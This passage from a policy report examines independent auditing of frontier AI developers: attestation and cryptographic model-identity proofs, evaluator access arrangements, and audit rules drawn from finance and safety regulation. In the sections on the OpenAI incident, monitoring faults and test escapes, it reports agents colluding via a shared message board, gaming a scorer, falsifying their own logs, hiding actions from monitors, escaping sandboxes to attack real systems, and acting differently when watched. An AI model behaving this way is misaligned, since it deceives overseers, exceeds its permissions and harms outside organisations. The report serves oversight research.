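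Newer chips may add much less computing overhead. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported testing a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an Nvidia graphics chip. They put the overhead below 5 percent, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia. The auditors could keep their questions secret from Google without seeing the model's weights. This is progress, because the research on prior knowledge shows that private questions are valuable.

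But the pilot didn't connect the model in the enclave to the one that Google's customers use. The auditors couldn't inspect all the code, because rewriting Google's private code would have taken too much work. They also relied on Google to sign and check the attestation. Google owned the model and the cloud service it ran on, and employed about half the researchers, so the auditors still had to trust the company a good deal. Larger models need many chips working together, which the pilot didn't attempt.

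An attestation also has to cover more than the weights, because changing a filter can make an audited model unsafe. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that attestations include the settings that control how the model picks words, the software that runs it and the filters on its answers.

### Mathematical proofs of identity

Cryptography can let an auditor identify a model without trusting a chip manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the company to one model without revealing the weights. For each answer, the company can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about the model.

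These proofs take far too long for everyday use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

Auditors would save time by checking only some of the answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company commits to a model and keeps a sealed record of how it produced each answer, and auditors later check a random selection. If a substitute model had written 5 percent of the answers and every check were perfect, checking 59 answers would give a 95 percent chance of catching the substitution. The company can't prepare for these checks, because the auditor chooses which answers to examine after the company has given them.

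Proving that the tested model is the one in use does not show that the audit was any good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass on questions its developer has already seen and do badly on new ones. The auditor therefore needs new questions, and the company must commit to its model before seeing them.

Auditors can compare models from two sources today without special equipment, at least for public models. Attestation and cryptographic proofs would give stronger evidence, but only the developer can build them into its service. A company that does not care about safety will do that only if a law or an important customer demands it.

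## How much have AI companies let outside evaluators see?

No American law yet gives outside evaluators a right to inspect an AI company, so they see whatever the company agrees to show them. During 2025 and 2026, some companies went from letting outsiders test a finished model to letting them read internal records and then work in the office. The terms of access still vary widely, even between evaluators of the same company.

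Many of the evaluators are small non-profits. Besides METR and Apollo Research, the field includes Redwood Research, which studies whether AI models might escape human control; SecureBio, which works on biological threats; and Transluce, which studies how models behave. Goodfire, a commercial laboratory, studies the calculations inside models.

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The two companies also tested each other's models in 2025, as OODA Loop reported. A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, but it may be lenient if it expects the other company to report on its models in return.

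### From testing models to checking claims

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

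METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to audits, because METR judges whether the company's evidence supports its claims. METR's October 2025 review covered a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted version, and it discussed in its published review what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

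A reviewer can read a full report without seeing the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 claims about how far AI could automate AI research. Anthropic based these claims largely on internal tests and monitoring and a survey of how its staff used the models. It had shared only some of this evidence with METR, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of its report. A company that did not care about safety could publish a confident summary of a staff survey and withhold the survey itself.

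Google and Meta have also given METR access, though this has produced less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR states that none of the four removed information important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

xAI was not among the four. The list of work that METR has published since 2025 includes several separate reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of Google, Meta or xAI. This doesn't show that xAI refused anyone access. METR may not have asked, and other evaluators may have had access without publishing anything.

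### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported their findings in August.

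OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found one another through a shared software store, which they turned into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that only one or two agents took part.

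Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' actions were aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all of them apparently small trials. The computer logs that auditors rely on may therefore be wrong even if no employee has altered them.

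It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have found or published on its own. It was running its own investigation at the same time and published its report on the same day as the outsiders' reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outsiders' work, but the company did not show it to them before publication.

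The original plan gave the investigators two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that it was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice. It eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This set overlapped with the first.

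To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. If they had left after two days, they would have had only a much smaller sample that the company had chosen.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. In July, METR had asked that outside investigators be allowed to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

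The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided for free. Some of the agents on the message board ran on the same model. The investigators warn that their AI assistants had much worse judgement than human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the assistants' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

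The investigators agreed to cover only seven questions and the period from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had asked for one of the questions, which was whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the investigators did not examine either of these.

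OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state that they noted anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues also admit that they felt some of the pressure that evaluators had described to Bauer-Kahan. They worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they write that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their openness is a reason to trust them, but readers can't tell what they would have written without that worry.

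### Faults in the monitoring systems

AI companies use software to monitor what agents do inside the company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions.

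The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

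Both exercises helped the companies learn about weaknesses before an agent exploited them. The public learned much less, because readers of the OpenAI summary can't judge how serious the faults were or whether the fixes work.

### Anthropic's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company for longer than a short visit and have continuing access to some of its systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept such assessors. He promised that Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish their findings. Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised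 to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Negotiations over the details were harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. According to a later Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic then became more flexible.

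Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees have offices and computers at the company and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text.

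Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR also keeps the team apart from its other staff, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six learn.

Most outside evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those at the top level also get access much like an employee's. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, which is reviewing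 what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, is at the lowest level.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It said they would see some of what its own researchers see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

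Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether the models have tried it inside the company, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

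METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't yet settled its scope.

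Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and it fits the definition of an audit less well than the other three.

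Apollo can normally speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

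Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who thinks managers rushed a test might complain to a colleague on Slack, but would have to be brave to approach an assessor who must tell the company about the conversation.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with the Hugging Face investigators. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the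 investigators, so he knows the arrangements well, but he also has a personal dispute with the company.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can follow a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

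Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company can often approve or reject individual members of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary and useful, but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules and commitments. Illinois will require an auditor to check this from 2028.

The table compares the most extensive METR or embedded-assessor arrangement known at each developer.

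| Developer | Who looked, and when | What they could see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six METR staff, from October 2026 | Roughly what its risk teams see, except customer data, privileged information and model design | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can challenge publicly |
| OpenAI | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, from November 2026 | Selected models, data and records; contact with staff is limited, and Slack is closed | The assessors, after OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
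| Google and Meta | METR, in a pilot from February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Information about agents used inside the company | METR published the report and noted important redactions |
| xAI | No separate METR review since 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

### Too close to the company?

Some critics think embedding is a mistake even on generous terms. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. An assessor who never gets to know the staff may not find out which documents matter.

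An assessor who uses an employee's account may also see slightly better behaviour than the public does. In one study, Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the differences were small on average.

The more than 200 researchers and evaluators who signed the September letter want AI companies to invite several outside groups and give them editorial control and staff-level access. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Anthropic comes close to giving METR this control and access, but no other group gets them. OpenAI has invited four groups, but all of them have less access than its safety staff. They are also studying different subjects, so if one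 leaves out a problem, the others probably won't notice.

### When the test lets the model out

Giving outsiders more access can be dangerous. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Kelly reports in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs*, a software vendor's blog post, that in three incidents Claude models had reached the internet from inside a third-party test environment and broken into real organisations' computer systems. In one of these incidents, a model had published a malicious software package.

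Three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but each affected a real organisation. Anthropic had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. Evaluators often need this to learn what a model can do at its worst. It made the models more dangerous than the ones customers use, and they were running in an environment that an outside party had set up. On August 31 Anthropic published changes that included new security rules for evaluators.

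Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models, and that it had later detected systematic probing of its public systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A small non-profit would still struggle to protect a frontier model's weights as well as a large company can, so it makes sense for assessors to work on the company's premises and use its equipment.

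### Which restrictions have a good reason?

Keeping customer data private protects people outside the company, because customers have not agreed to let assessors read their conversations. Anthropic also has a reasonable case for withholding the design of its models, because METR may assess a competitor next and even honest researchers can't forget what they have learned. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them.

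Security also justifies keeping some findings secret for a while. Details of how agents can avoid OpenAI's monitoring would help attackers, and perhaps the agents, until OpenAI fixes the problem. But security doesn't justify forbidding evaluators to disclose that the company redacted something. Readers who see "OpenAI removed two paragraphs about monitoring" learn that the summary is incomplete, and the sentence is almost no help to an attacker. Forbidding it mainly protects the company's reputation. So does requiring approval from a communications department, since lawyers and security staff can check a report for secrets without that department's help.

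Legal privilege is harder to judge. Companies need to ask their lawyers for advice in private. But a company that did not care about safety could copy a lawyer into every discussion of a failed test and then claim that it was privileged. An assessor who can't read the messages can't easily tell whether such a claim is legitimate.

Security is a weaker reason for limiting assessors' access to staff than for limiting their access to details of model design. OpenAI's assessors can already see unreleased models and some of its source code, which would help a competitor more than an engineer's opinion about a rushed test. Slack probably contains business plans and personal matters unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could open only the channels where staff discuss safety. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR, so a frontier developer can evidently work without a list of approved contacts.

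The terms of access alone don't show whether a company cares about safety. OpenAI's narrow terms may simply reflect its lawyers' caution about an arrangement that few companies have tried. No law required it to admit the Hugging Face investigators, and it gave them more time and data when the first set proved incomplete. A company that doesn't care about safety might still offer generous terms because it expects a flattering report to help its business. A list of what assessors asked for and what the company refused would be better evidence. METR has promised to describe the limits on its access in its report on Anthropic.

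## Which audit rules work against a company that does not care?

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI see what those companies have agreed to show them. A company that only wants to pass its audit will agree to as little as it can, so audit rules have to work without its goodwill. Several rules make one kind of evasion harder or more expensive. Each can fail, and most of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

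### How closely the auditor looks

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much access, time and effort support an audit's conclusion. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Rough cost | Ready in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Runs private tests, tries to get round the safeguards, interviews key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes |
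| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, past incidents | Repeats some of the company's own tests, examines how managers made decisions, checks that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, all training data, safety-related internal messages, any relevant employee | Monitors models and computing continuously, reviews major decisions as managers make them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
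| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and the company's physical sites | Sends several independent teams, inspects at short notice, takes sample chips apart to look for tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A company that doesn't care about safety can easily get that result by offering its best-behaved system, because the auditor has no way to learn about the others.

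An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. If a company tests for two days and writes up a month of testing, the auditor will probably notice that the logs cover only two days. To hide this, the company would have to forge the logs too, and the auditor might not notice the forgery. Brundage and colleagues state that auditors at this level still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

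The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are meant to deal with deception. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any part of the company and would catch most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high, because a company could tamper with the monitoring system itself. AAL-4 is meant to rule out even that tampering. Its methods come partly from arms control, where each country assumes the other will cheat if it can.

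Both levels depend on compute accounting, which means checking what a company's chips were used for. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over a 30-day month (100,000 × 24 × 30). If the company's records account for 65 million of these, it could have used the other 7 million to secretly train a model that takes 5 million. If the records account for all but 500,000, it can't have secretly trained a model of that size on those chips that month. The auditor also needs to know that the company has no other chips and that the records are genuine.

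In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons why the top levels weren't yet feasible. First, an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than checking what is there. For example, an employee can carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Second, some dangerous changes take seconds, so the auditor has to monitor the company constantly. Third, the records that would convince an outsider are often the ones a thief or competitor would most want.

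There has been some progress on the third problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the secure-enclave trial of a small Gemini model, in which both Google and the outside testers had real secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial, in 2024, used only public stand-ins for such secrets, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

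But MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that no safety score from the 2026 trial reached the public, and that the main expense was negotiating contracts and reviewing code. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions of this technology don't usually suit the largest models, and they give limited protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't show an auditor whether the company has another model.

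Access to people has improved more than the technology has. METR's access at Anthropic is close to AAL-3 in some respects, but it excludes the models' design and began only in October. Nobody appears to have published an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 by December 2026, so Brundage and colleagues' judgement still holds.

AAL-3 also requires someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie.

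*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the existing literature, but a higher assurance level only makes an auditor more certain about whether a company meets the standard. If a safety framework only requires managers to "consider" test results, an AAL-4 auditor can establish beyond doubt that they did, and the company can still comply without acting on the results.

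### Visits without warning

Inspectors who arrive unannounced can catch a company that hides evidence before visits, as PIP did with its industrial silicone. There is good evidence that random workplace inspections make people safer. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied random inspections by California's safety regulator, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

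Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces went on to have 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, credit ratings or employment, or put firms out of business. Because the regulator chose the workplaces at random, they are unlikely to have been just the ones that were about to improve anyway.

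American law generally forbids giving employers advance notice of these inspections. But the researchers compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so they couldn't measure how much the surprise mattered. Lars Ehlers and colleagues tested surprise directly in a nationwide randomised trial of Danish hospitals, published in 2017. Inspectors who arrived unannounced were no better at finding quality problems than those who gave notice.

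This result may not apply to a company that doesn't care about safety. A hospital can't retrain its nurses in the few weeks before a visit, and most hospitals probably aren't hiding much. PIP, by contrast, needed only a few hours to move some barrels. Surprise is useful when the evidence is easy to hide and the company wants to hide it. An AI company might be able to hide its test records easily and want to do so.

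An inspector who arrives at an AI company without warning could ask an engineer to open the original log of a test, or to rerun the test while the inspector watches. But someone could edit the log remotely while the inspector waits at reception. Surprise inspections therefore work better if the inspector has a right to enter immediately and the company can't change its logs without leaving a trace.

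The law can also punish obstruction with large fines. In 2006, European competition officials made a surprise visit to the German energy company E.ON. They locked the documents they had collected in a room overnight and sealed the door. In the morning the seal was broken. The company offered innocent explanations, and the officials couldn't show that anyone had taken a document. The European Commission still fined it €38 million, because breaking the seal was an offence in itself. An AI law could also make a missing log an offence, with a fine at least as large as the one the log could have led to.

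Unannounced visits are still necessary at a company with embedded assessors, especially at data centres where those assessors don't normally work. Embedded assessors are already in the building, so they don't need to arrive by surprise, but the staff know who they are and where they sit.

### Someone to check the auditors

An auditor who does no real work is useful to a company that only wants a clean report. After Enron collapsed, the United States dealt with this problem in finance by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, and can fine a firm or ban it from this work. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question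 the people who did the work. Listed companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't need to keep auditors happy.

Many foreign companies list their shares in New York, and some of their governments used to prevent the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors. This allowed the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux to measure whether inspections help. In 2016 he reported that auditors who could face an inspection were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

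Inspections haven't made poor audits rare. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had done too little work to support their opinion in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024, when it was about 20 percent for the four largest American firms. As in the earlier inspections, the sample leans towards riskier audits. The PCAOB was also supervising BF Borgers during the years when the firm allegedly faked audits.

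An audit firm that only wants to pass inspection can cheat its inspectors too. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done badly in PCAOB inspections. According to the SEC, it then hired people from the PCAOB and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Senior staff arranged for colleagues to review and improve the working papers for those audits after KPMG had signed its opinions. A KPMG partner reported the scheme in 2017. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered employees' cheating on training exams.

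The leak helped KPMG because the PCAOB inspects only a sample of audits, so knowing which ones was useful. An AI supervisor could avoid part of this problem by examining every audit of a large frontier developer, if there are only six or seven a year. Its inspectors would still choose which tests to repeat, and would have to keep that choice secret from people who might soon want jobs at the audit firm.

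A supervisor also needs political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision because it broke the rules for budget bills. The SEC then replaced the PCAOB's leaders and cut its 2026 budget by about 9 percent. A company that expects the government to weaken or abolish the supervisor in a few years has less reason to insist on a careful auditor today.

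Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the opinion article *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl doubts that such threats work. He points out that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000, and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. With only a handful of AI auditors, officials might be just as reluctant to ban one. Smaller penalties, such as making the auditor repeat the work at its own expense, may be easier to use.

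### Employees who know the truth

Forged records may fool an auditor, but the person who forged them knows they are false. In the large American frauds that Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied, employees exposed more cases than auditors did. Rules that encourage employees to speak up make it riskier for a company to involve several people in a deception.

The employees in those cases usually suffered for it. In 82 percent of the cases where the three economists could identify the employee, he or she had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Many laws forbid this kind of retaliation, but an employer can usually find another reason for a dismissal, and a lawsuit takes years.

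Paying employees to report fraud seems to help. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals that a company has cheated the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. This applies to much of healthcare, because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare may differ from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large. The economists found no evidence that the rewards led to more baseless lawsuits.

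A whistleblower reward set as a share of the fine won't work well under the Illinois Act. The SEC's whistleblower programme pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in successful cases. The same share of Illinois's largest fine for a first violation would be between $100,000 and $300,000. An AI engineer who might lose $2 million in unvested shares would have no financial reason to speak up. To work, a fixed reward would have to be much larger, and someone other than the company would have to guarantee it. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower rewards in AAL-4, for people who reveal hidden computing or theft.

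Whistleblower laws can also fail to protect the people who know most. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who is told to delete a log would have to rely on more general laws.

Cases like the dismissals at OpenAI are hard to judge from outside. Two of the three researchers believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues "are afraid to speak". OpenAI disputes this account.

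A law can reduce this fear by naming an outside person whom employees may always contact, and by making it illegal to require them to report the conversation. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does the opposite by requiring Apollo to tell OpenAI if an employee approaches Apollo without approval. Whistleblowers also need officials who will listen, and Germany's regulator did not listen in the Wirecard case.

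### Executives who have to sign

A company can pay a fine out of its revenue, but executives have to serve prison sentences themselves. Personal liability is therefore useful against a company whose managers gain from a release today and expect shareholders to pay any penalty later.

The best-known rule of this kind is in American finance. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

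Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this rule, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. HealthSouth had exaggerated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its finance chief pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

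If liability depends on what executives know, they have a reason not to find out. An AI company's chief executive could ask for a one-page summary of safety tests and never meet the people who ran them. To prevent this, a law can require executives to certify what they did, for example that they read the full test report, asked the head of safety whether anyone objected to the release, and attached the answer. It is much harder to be honestly mistaken about having done these things.

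There isn't much evidence that certification makes companies more honest. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of nearly 1,000 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and two co-authors found that investors hardly reacted, which suggests that they learned little from the signatures. But share prices don't directly measure honesty, and many other rules changed at about the same time, so the effect of certification is hard to isolate.

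Strict personal liability may also discourage careful people from running safety teams, because they could go to prison for a colleague's lie. That would leave these jobs to people who worry less. The person who signs should therefore be the one who can stop the release. Otherwise a company could give the duty to a junior manager and carry on as before.

The Illinois Act fines the developer, not individual executives, but it does require the lead auditor to sign the audit report. Brundage and colleagues cite research that found such signatures improved results in financial auditing, so the Illinois rule may help even without a penalty for the auditor.

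### Power to stop training or a release

A company can accept a bad audit report and a fine if it can still sell the model. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, half of it from its newest model. Suspending sales of that model for two weeks would cost the developer about $960 million in revenue, roughly 320 times the highest Illinois fine for a single repeat violation. Few companies would risk that to save $40 million on testing.

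Past cases suggest this kind of threat changes behaviour. Volkswagen confessed when American officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models. For more than a decade, China refused to let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress threatened in a 2020 law to ban trading in those companies' shares. China agreed to inspections in 2022, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access.

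Regulators can also use a stop power before an accident. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. These are individual cases chosen because the power worked, and nobody has tested it in an experiment.

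Officials are often reluctant to use such a large power. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. If hospitals and banks depend on an AI model, switching it off may do immediate harm, while the danger of leaving it on is uncertain. A company can make officials more reluctant by getting as many customers as possible to depend on the model before anyone examines it closely.

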